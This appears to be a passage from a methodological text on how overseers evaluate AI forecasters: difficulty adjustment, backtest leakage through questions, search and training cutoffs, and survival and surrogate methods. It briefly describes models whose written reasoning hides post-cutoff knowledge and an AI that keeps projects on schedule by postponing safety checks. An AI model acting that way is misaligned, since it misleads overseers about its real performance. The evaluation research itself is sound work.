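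Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the test measures difficulty in two ways. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, and their difficulty is the Brier score of the platform's own forecast, which works like an appraisal in the ratio index. If the average difficulty is 0.08, a forecaster who scores 0.15 on a question where the market scored 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.15 − 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.03. A forecaster who scores 0.02 where the market scored 0.01 gets 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, which is worse.

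The other half of the questions are generated from data series such as share prices, and many have no market forecast. For these questions, a regression treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and an error. It can link forecasters who never answered the same question, much as buildings B and C link 2022 to 2024. If model M scores 0.02 worse than the human forecasters on the questions they share, and model N scores 0.03 better than M on a later set, then N's estimated score is 0.01 better than the humans'. Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.01, a chain of two links has a standard error of 0.014 and a chain of four has one of 0.02.

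GPT-4.5, for example, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues describe the comparison between them as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

Both adjustments rely on the doubtful assumption that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. In Li and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 had similar scores overall, but on the same 34 geopolitical questions Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested the assumption on 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts. When the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore makes forecasters who happen to get hard questions look better than they are. The superforecasters got almost no such advantage from their mix of questions, and Dominus found that correcting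 for it changed their score by only 0.0006.

The adjustment is imperfect, but much better than none. Dominus reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score.

### What the current results show

The institute based its July 2026 parity claim on tests comparing AI systems with superforecasters. The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for the leading system, made by Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions from forecasting platforms, Cassi's system became the first AI system with a named maker to rank above the superforecasters.

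Dominus recalculated those market scores in August. Relative to the market's forecast, Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 lower (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 lower (0.0016 to 0.0354). The two intervals cover nearly the same range, and the superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 questions. The results are good evidence that Cassi and the superforecasters perform similarly, but they give little indication of which is ahead.

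ForecastBench publishes these results on another scale, the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. It equals (1 − √score) × 100, so that perfect forecasts get 100 and a constant 50% gets 50. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty in the formula, which rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions entered the pool:

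- **April:** (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 80.3
- **August:** (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 75.6

Anyone who compared a new model's August figure with the humans' April figure would have underrated the model. A fair comparison of two forecasters uses figures from the same date, or their scores relative to the market, which do not change once the questions have resolved.

Early rankings also move as more questions resolve, much as a repeat-sales index is revised when new sales come in. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board in March 2026. By April, after more questions had resolved, three had dropped below the superforecasters. But by July, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 submissions above the superforecasters on that board, which covers only questions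 generated from data series.

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but one of its objections is hard to dismiss. The company's *Not So Fast* points out that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. A difficulty adjustment accounts for differences between questions, but it can't show how the same people would do under better conditions. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

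### Comparing forecasters on shared questions

The alternative is to give both sides the same questions at the same time. The forecasting platform Metaculus does this each season with a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. It picks the AI systems by their results on questions the professionals don't answer, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't get a system selected. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

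In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team scored −20.03 on 93 shared questions. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25 on 99, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to +2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). By both approaches, then, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now about level.

Shared questions remove the need to estimate difficulty, but they take up skilled people's time every season. They are also few, and most resolve within months. ForecastBench can compare hundreds of systems over thousands of questions, but it relies on its adjustment for difficulty. An overseer with a small budget could combine the two approaches by having human experts judge a few dozen of the AI's cases each year, which would add new direct comparisons to the chain.

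Even then, the mix of systems behind a series of head-to-head scores changes over time. Metaculus selects a new AI team each season, so the rise from −20.03 to −0.26 shows progress by the best available systems rather than by any single system.

### Indices built from the estimates under test

An overseer can't check an AI against an index that the AI's own estimates determine. Suppose the AI revalues all 1,000 buildings every quarter and the overseer uses the average as a market index. If the market falls by 10% but the AI's valuations fall by only 4%, the index also falls by 4%. The AI then seems to have followed the market exactly, as it would however much prices had changed.

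The ratio index is the average ratio of sale prices to the AI's estimates. If it falls from 1.02 to 0.93, either the market has fallen or the AI has begun to overvalue buildings. Estimates all made on a single base date can't reflect later events, so an index based on them mainly tracks the market. If the AI instead makes a new estimate just before each sale, the index tracks the AI's bias. An overseer who wants to separate market changes from the AI's bias needs both sets of estimates, or a market index from another source.

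A sale can also influence the index used to judge it. If a small market has only three sales, and one price is 12% above the AI's estimate while the other two match theirs, prices average 4% above the estimates. Treating that 4% as market movement hides a third of the 12% error. Leaving the tested sale out of the index prevents this.

Forecasting scores become circular when the difficulty of a question is measured by the scores of the forecasters being tested. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score of all the tested systems on each question. This ranks the systems fairly against one another, but it can't show progress over time. If every system improves by 0.05, the average also improves by 0.05 and the adjusted scores stay the same.

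ForecastBench's regression avoids this only because some forecasters appear in several rounds and serve as fixed points of comparison. An old model used this way can still drift, because its information about current events becomes more outdated. New questions then look harder than they are, and newer models look better. Presumably for this reason, ForecastBench excludes models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

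A market forecast is a safer reference because the AI doesn't produce it, but an AI that can see the forecast may copy it. ForecastBench gives entrants on its main board the market's forecast from ten days earlier. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the forecasts it saw. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than they would have by copying the forecast. After allowing for the number of tests, none did significantly better. A good score on market questions can therefore mostly reflect the market's accuracy, so an overseer should check how much the AI improved on the forecast it was given.

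### Drift, group averages and single estimates

An index can support a claim that an AI's average error has drifted if the drift is larger than the noise. For the invented buildings, with 60 sales a year and absolute errors that have a standard deviation of 7.2 points, the margin of error on a change between two years is about 2.6 points. A rise in the average absolute error from 9.6% to 11% could easily be chance, but a rise to 13% would suggest drift unless the mix of buildings had changed in a way the index missed.

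The index can also support claims about groups, such as whether the AI does worse on offices than on shops, but each group needs enough outcomes. If six sales of half-empty offices showed an average error of 20%, that average would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Pooling several years of sales would reduce the uncertainty but hide any change within those years. The claims also apply only to the kinds of cases in the index. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that it is still unknown how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions.

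An index can't show whether a single estimate is right. If a sound index shows that values fell by 10%, and individual buildings vary around it with a standard deviation of 12%, one building could have lost a third of its value and another could have gained 14%. If an AI reports a 30% fall for a particular building, the overseer has to look at that building to find out whether the AI made a gross error or accounted for something the index doesn't capture, such as the main tenant leaving.

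## Testing forecasters on past events instead of waiting

An accuracy index takes years to build because each year's outcomes have to arrive first. A backtest avoids the wait by asking a model to forecast past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Suppose the overseer of the 1,000 buildings also has records of 600 older sales. The AI can estimate what each building was worth a year before it sold, and the overseer can score all 600 estimates the same day. Collecting 600 new outcomes would take ten years at 60 sales a year. With 600 sales instead of 60, the margin of error on the average signed error would fall from 3 percentage points to about 1.

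Forecasting researchers run backtests for the same reason. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked as of 1 July 2026 whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the first quarter's 0.6%. The official figure was published on 13 August, so anyone testing a new model on the question can score its forecast immediately.

The score is useful only if the model doesn't know what happened next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this knowledge can come from the question itself, from search results or from the model's training.

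### Questions that give away the answer

A backtest can include only questions that have already been settled, and this can reveal the answer. Suppose a visitor from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade the answer. The answer must be yes, because only a discovery could settle the question before the deadline. Paleka and colleagues give a real example from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if she had died.

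Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in two published datasets. One contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including some with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early, so a model that knew the date of the test could answer them without any forecasting skill. In the other dataset, where every question had resolved by August 2024, at least 10% had resolved early. A model with a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and perfect answers on the early ones would score 0.192 overall on the first dataset and 0.18 on the second. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that any published result depended on this flaw.

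The remedy is to use only questions that the tester could have resolved by now, whatever the answer turned out to be. These are usually questions whose deadlines have passed, so fewer are available.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by picking events from calendars and news published before the forecast date, and by setting thresholds with a fixed rule. They acknowledge that some questions in their first release were still written with the outcomes visible.

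### Searches that return later knowledge

A forecaster needs current information, so many backtests let the model search the web for pages dated before the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used past Metaculus questions to check how well the date filters work. A language model read every page and rated how much it revealed about the outcome.

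| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with a page that strongly indicated the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that stated the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some websites had updated an old page without changing its date. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were old but had a sidebar of recent headlines. Some pages had the wrong date, and a few revealed the answer by what they left out, such as a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

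El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page stating the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages that revealed a lot. Because they chose questions with a known leak, the average effect across all questions would be smaller. They also used the same model to rate the pages and make the forecasts, though its ratings agreed with people's on 76% of 134 sampled pages.

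In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured how much leaks of later information influenced forecasts. They split each model's explanation into separate claims, estimated how much each claim moved the forecast, and checked when it first became public. On 827 questions that resolved after the models' training had ended, later information accounted for 17–19% of the total influence when the models used date-limited search and less than 1% when they didn't search. Checking every claim and removing those that came too late cut the share to about 3–4%.

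Even when a page contains no later information, its place in search results can hint at later events, because today's search engines rank old pages using today's knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A safer method is to search an archive captured before the forecast date. Wang and colleagues used 20.1 million archived news pages, plus live web pages that another model screened without seeing the question. That model withheld 16% of the live pages. Searching the archive alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement from searching both, so leaks from live pages can't explain most of the improvement.

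### Unreliable training cutoffs

A better archive doesn't help if the model read about the outcome during training. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data are supposed to end, but Paleka and colleagues call these dates "more of a guideline than a guarantee". The stated cutoff of one version of GPT-4o was October 2023. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. The model may have guessed this, because in October the press had discussed a possible visit.

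A model's stated knowledge cutoff can be too late or too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, although OpenAI gave a cutoff in mid-2024. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a documented cutoff of about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but cites an audit that puts it in July. An overseer who relied on the May date could wrongly assume that the model had not read about June's events.

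The release date is safer, because a model whose weights don't change can't have learned about later events. But the developer can add newer facts to the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Anthropic's instructions for one version of Claude reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

Some researchers have instead told models to ignore everything they learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine models and 477 questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Without the instruction, the models did much better on events from before their knowledge cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned anything after the date they were given, so an overseer who read it would have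 found little wrong.

Two of the models had different training cutoffs, which allowed a more direct comparison. On events from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, with training data up to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On events after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. DeepSeek may have memorised the answers for the 2024 events, or its training data may only have included more information about the weeks leading up to them.

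### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, separate three things that can improve a backtest score:

- **Skill** is the forecasting ability that the test is meant to measure.
- **Recency** is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close a question is to the training cutoff. A model knows more about the background to an event next month than to one next year.
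- **Leakage** is information about the outcome itself.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and treats better scores on the earlier questions as a warning. Zhang and Stadie ran the same kind of check on five leading models where leakage should have been impossible, comparing earlier and later questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. Four of the models did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale after adjusting for difficulty. When all five were compared over the same short period, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. The false alarms therefore came from the length of the test period, during which the models' knowledge became outdated.

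The problem is that the overseer sees only one number where two are needed:

measured error = honest error − leakage

Honest error is the error the model would have made using legitimate knowledge alone. After the cutoff there is no leakage, so measured error equals honest error. Before the cutoff, the overseer sees only the measured error, which is honest error minus any reduction from leakage. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Its honest error before the cutoff may have been 0.15, in which case recency explains the whole change, or 0.20, in which case leakage does.

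Since a Brier score can't exceed 1, the inflation is between 0 and 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone can't narrow this interval. Testing more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but leave the interval just as wide, as with the worst-case bounds for unsold buildings. The upper end is unrealistic because it requires every honest forecast to be certain and wrong. If the overseer assumes that the honest forecasts were no worse than a constant 50%, which scores 0.25, the inflation is at most 0.10, but the model could still have no leakage or no skill.

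Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either. The earlier questions may have been harder, and leakage may have raised their scores enough to hide the difference.

### Why a partial leak does most of the damage

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie describe the leak as a pull towards the truth:

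forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the leaked signal that the model uses, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Using the leak shrinks the gap between forecast and outcome to (1 − w) times what it would be without the leak, so the squared error shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². The share of the squared error that disappears is 1 − (1 − w)², which equals w(2 − w).

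The table shows an event that happened and that the model would honestly have put at 40%.

| Share of signal used (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of full inflation, w(2 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome produces three-quarters of the inflation of a full leak, because the Brier score squares the error, and halving the error cuts its square to a quarter. The inflation also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without the leak. If the model would have given 90% to an event that happened, its Brier score would have been 0.01, and no leak could improve it by more than that. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on events that surprised people, where a good score also looks most impressive.

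Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included invented news reports about 988 past questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only the first copy's reports stated the outcomes. The number of reports per question varied at random. With no reports, the copies scored about the same. A single report improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. The researchers then grouped the questions by difficulty and compared each group's result with the formula's prediction at two different numbers of reports. The prediction fell within the margin of error in seven of ten cases. It was too high for the hardest questions, where the model used less of the information in the reports.

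The formula assumes that leaked information always pulls the forecast towards the truth. A false rumour in the training data would do the opposite.

### A jump at the cutoff

To measure leakage, the overseer needs information from outside the backtest, such as a reliable cutoff date for the model's training data. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions get further from the cutoff, but memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. If the Brier score is 0.15 for questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.19 for those that resolved just after, the sudden difference of 0.04 is a sign of leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

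The method assumes that the cutoff date is correct and that, without leakage, the model's error would have changed smoothly across it. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, but a model may have read far more about events from two years earlier.

In the planted test, the method found a jump of 0.052 at the right date for the copy that had read the outcomes, and 0.012 for the copy that had not. But the actual inflation averaged 0.024 per question. Much of the excess probably arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the first copy lean towards "no" on every question. That lean worsened its scores after the cutoff and so made the jump larger. With real training data, the jump can also be smaller, because the model may have seen little text about the final weeks before its cutoff.

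### A clean comparison model

The other source is a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, and the second model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.23 on the same questions. Leakage can't explain the second model's change of 0.04. Subtracting that from the tested model's change of 0.06 leaves 0.02, and adding this to 0.15 gives a corrected score of 0.17 for the earlier period.

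This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without leakage the two models' scores would have changed by the same amount, even if one model is better than the other. A weak comparison model may gain little from recent knowledge, so its score changes too little and the tested model appears to have leakage. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the outdated GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, the estimated leakage for one Qwen model rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, a better match, the estimate was not significantly above zero.

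### Results for frontier models

Zhang and Stadie compared each of four leading models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) with two models that had later cutoffs. None of the four showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the clean model, five models that had looked suspicious on the simple check showed no significant leakage after correction.

These results don't rule out leakage. The tests would usually have detected only effects of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, so they could have missed a leak of 0.04. That would be over four times the difference between the best and worst of the four Claude models that Li, Li and Cong tested on Polymarket questions. The developer of the Qwen model also gives only a year for its cutoff, so the test could have missed leakage that was equal on both sides of the chosen date.

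Zhang and Stadie did find one sign of leakage. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models made before events resolved, which can't contain leaks. GPT-5.5's advantage over such forecasts from two older OpenAI models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the same method gave false shifts of up to 0.048 at other dates. The comparison with the two later models had shown a drop of only 0.034, possibly because those models had memorised some of the same outcomes. The evidence suggests some leakage in GPT-5.5 but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

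The jump test also worked on programming problems, where other evidence of leakage already existed. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9 percentage points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model's rate dropped significantly at the other dates tested.

### Training models on past events

Past events can also be used to teach forecasting. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the model Qwen3-32B this way at the company Lightning Rod Labs. The model was given only news published before a set date and estimated the probability of a later event. A separate model with access to later news then determined what had happened.

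The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The model made four attempts at each question, and training strengthened the reasoning behind those that scored above the average of the four. If the attempts were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and the event happened, the last two would score above the average of −0.30. One question can therefore reward overconfidence, but over many questions the best strategy is to give honest probabilities.

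Training used 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The test questions had later forecast dates. The same automated process produced 500 of them, and people wrote the other 293 for Metaculus.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, automated | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
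| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Before training, it had done barely better than always predicting 50%, so it had plenty of room to improve.

The method avoids some of the problems with backtests because it writes each question using only earlier information and doesn't use live search. But it relies on the dates that publishers put on their articles, and El Lahib and colleagues found pages whose stated dates were wrong. The method also discards questions that the second model can't settle with confidence. If events that never happened get less news coverage, this would remove more "no" answers than "yes" answers.

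The method also relies on the stated training cutoff. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so the release date can't rule out that its pretraining data covered the training events or the earliest test events. But the model scored poorly before the forecasting training, with the same pretraining data. Memorised answers could explain the improvement only if the forecasting training taught the model to use them.

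Training also gave the model information that the larger model didn't get about late 2024, shortly before the test period. Some of its lead may therefore come from more recent knowledge rather than skill, although both models could read current news with each question. Paleka and colleagues warn of a similar problem within training. If a model learns who won an election and then gets a question about the primaries, it can work out part of the answer. Putting the events in date order prevents this, but then the model only practises forecasting a short way ahead.

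Later work has trained models to search for themselves. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on over 2,100 Polymarket questions, with several filters against leaks. On 265 test questions, the model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. Leaks could do more harm in training than in testing, because training would reward any way of searching that happened to turn up the answer.

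### What a backtest can certify

A careful backtest can come close to a live test. *FinForesight* (2026) compared the two for three models on three financial forecasting tasks, using events after the models' cutoffs. With ordinary search, backtest and live scores differed by an average of 0.120. Limiting the search to information available at the forecast date cut this gap to 0.062, and also using a language model to remove remaining leaks cut it to 0.029. With both controls, a backtest can support a claim that one model forecasts better than another on a given kind of question, if the difference between the two models' scores is well above the remaining gap.

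The claim covers only the period tested, because one event can decide many questions. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler who puts one side's chances at 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.41. If gamblers back both sides, one of them will top the ranking whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues recommend running several backtests with different starting dates, so that no single event decides them all.

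The forecast date should also come after the model's training ended. Otherwise the training data covers part of the period between the forecast and the outcome, even if it doesn't include the outcome. If the AI's training ended ten months ago, none of the 600 past sales can test a valuation made a year before the sale, and only about 35 can test one made three months before. These are all buildings that sold, so the backtest doesn't correct for selection either.

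For the same reason, a clean backtest of ten-year forecasts needs a model whose training data ended ten years ago. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve models for *DatedGPT*, with data ending in successive years from 2013 to 2024, and Kelly and Schwab (2026) built a larger series for the same years in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. An overseer could score a 2013 model's ten-year forecasts today. But the largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters, so its record would be weak evidence of how well a modern system forecasts. Overseers have to record current models' long-range forecasts now and score them when the outcomes arrive.

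A backtest also can't show what happens when people act on the forecasts. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) found that trading methods with strong backtests often did much worse on new data. Trading with real money also produced different results from simulated trading by the same methods over the same period, and none of the methods beat the market with real money.

Recorded forecasts can also show whether a backtest is inflated. Suppose the squared errors on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the questions are independent and similar in difficulty, comparing 1,000 backtest questions with 100 recorded forecasts would usually reveal an inflation of about 0.06, and using 500 recorded forecasts would usually reveal one of about 0.03.

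## Using early results to stand in for late ones

When an overseer records an AI's long-range forecasts, some cases finish early and others show early signs of how they will turn out. The overseer can use both kinds of evidence to judge the forecasts sooner, but either kind can mislead.

### Counting cases that are still open

A five-year loan can default in its third month, but a borrower who pays on schedule finishes only after five years. If nobody repays early, every loan whose outcome is known in the first few years is a default. Suppose an AI correctly gives each loan a 23% chance of default. Its Brier score on the loans that have finished so far is (0.23 − 1)² = 0.59, while an AI that gives every loan a 90% chance gets a better score, 0.01. Scoring only finished cases therefore rewards pessimism. Backtests have the same flaw when they include questions that resolved early.

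Suppose a bank makes 200 loans at the start of each year for three years, and the overseer checks them at the end of the third year. The loans still open are censored, meaning the record stops before their outcomes arrive. Survival methods, which medical researchers use when many patients are still alive at the end of a trial, count each open case for as long as someone has observed it.

| Year of the loan's life | Loans open at the start of that year | Defaults during it | Default rate |
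|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Second | 380 | 19 | 5% |
| Third | 180 | 9 | 5% |

All 600 loans have been through a first year, but only the older 400 have reached a second, and 20 of those 400 defaulted in the first. Multiplying the three yearly survival rates, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, gives an 85.7% chance that a loan lasts three years without default, so 14.3% default within three years. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Dividing the 58 defaults by all 600 loans would give only 9.7%, because most of the loans are less than three years old.

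The overseer can ask the AI for the chance of default within one, two and three years, and compare its average answers with 5%, 9.75% and 14.3%. The simplest way to score individual forecasts is to use the one-year forecasts for every loan that is at least a year old, because by then the overseer knows whether the loan defaulted in its first year.

The estimate assumes that newer loans will behave like older ones when they reach the same age. It will be too low if the bank has recently become less strict about lending. It will be too high if safe borrowers refinance and leave, because the remaining loans are riskier. The table also has no data on the fourth and fifth years. If the 5% rate continued through them, 22.6% of loans would default within five years.

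### Predicting the late result from an early one

Survival methods need some cases to reach the late stage. When none have, an overseer can use an early stand-in, which statisticians call a surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had shown that doing so reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Trials of new blood-pressure drugs therefore only had to show that the drugs lowered blood pressure.

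In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for an early result to be a valid stand-in for a final outcome. Once we know a person's early result, also knowing whether they had the treatment must not help us predict their final outcome. This means the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome must show up in the early result.

A single measure rarely meets that condition. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into one prediction of the late one:

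1. Take an old group whose early and late results are both known, and learn how to predict the late result from the early ones.
2. Run an experiment on a new group and record its early results.
3. Use the prediction rule from the old group to estimate each new person's late result. This estimate is the surrogate index.
4. Subtract the average index of the untreated people from that of the treated people.

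Suppose an AI plans a random half of a company's new projects, and the company won't know for five years which ones succeeded. Among its old projects, 60% of those on schedule at six months succeeded, compared with 30% of those running late. Of the new projects, 70% of those the AI planned are on schedule at six months, compared with 50% of the others. The predicted success rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% for the AI's projects and 45% for the rest, so the AI seems to raise the success rate by six percentage points.

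This estimate depends on three assumptions. First, the company must have assigned projects fairly, which the random draw ensures. Second, Prentice's condition must hold, and it would fail if the AI kept projects on schedule by postponing safety checks. If only 45% of the AI's on-schedule projects succeeded, its true success rate would be 40.5%, which is 4.5 points lower than without the AI. Third, the link between early and late results must be the same in both groups, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. If the market has changed so that 50% of on-schedule projects and 40% of late ones now succeed, the AI adds only two points.

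The World Bank's Development Impact blog illustrates the last assumption with a job-training scheme in Guatemala. An analyst with only Mexican records of how early employment leads to later employment would have good reason to worry about using them.

A stand-in can also fail when the treatment affects the late result only through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden common cause of early and late results makes the index overstate long-term effects. In the example, if well-run teams tend both to keep to schedule and to succeed, part of the 30-point gap between on-schedule and late projects comes from how the teams are run. Helping a badly run team meet its six-month target doesn't make it well run, so the AI's true benefit would be less than six points. According to the paper, a change to an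 online service could even raise short-term engagement while reducing the number of users who stay.

### A test with nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, Greater Avenues for Independence, which helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial had assigned 4,405 people in Riverside to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers had followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them. Their old group was 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had received training there.

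The programme actually raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes the average effect so far will continue. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies estimate long-run effects, calls this kind of estimate an "autosurrogate".

| Quarters of early results used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
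|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect seven and a half years early. The naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefit was large at first and then faded. The index was also close on earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter, compared with a true gain of $249 and a naive estimate of $327.

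However, Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. An analyst without those results might have stopped after three quarters and underestimated the effect by a third.

The nine-year results also let them test two of the assumptions. Among Riverside participants with the same background and the same first six quarters, training made almost no further difference to employment, as Prentice's condition requires. The comparability assumption failed, because Riverside residents had an average employment rate 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same early results, a statistically significant gap. One possible reason the estimate was still accurate is that a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the untreated group's average is subtracted from the treated group's.

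Without those assumptions, the early data would have shown very little. The effect on employment could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without Prentice's condition, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without comparability.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) checked the method on 200 product tests at Netflix, using two-month results as the long-term outcome. If Netflix had launched every change that the index rated a significant improvement, the two-month results would have supported 79% of those launches. The index would also have missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results supported. Even over two months, early results were useful for filtering changes but did not replace the later results.

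### Drugs that improved the marker and killed patients

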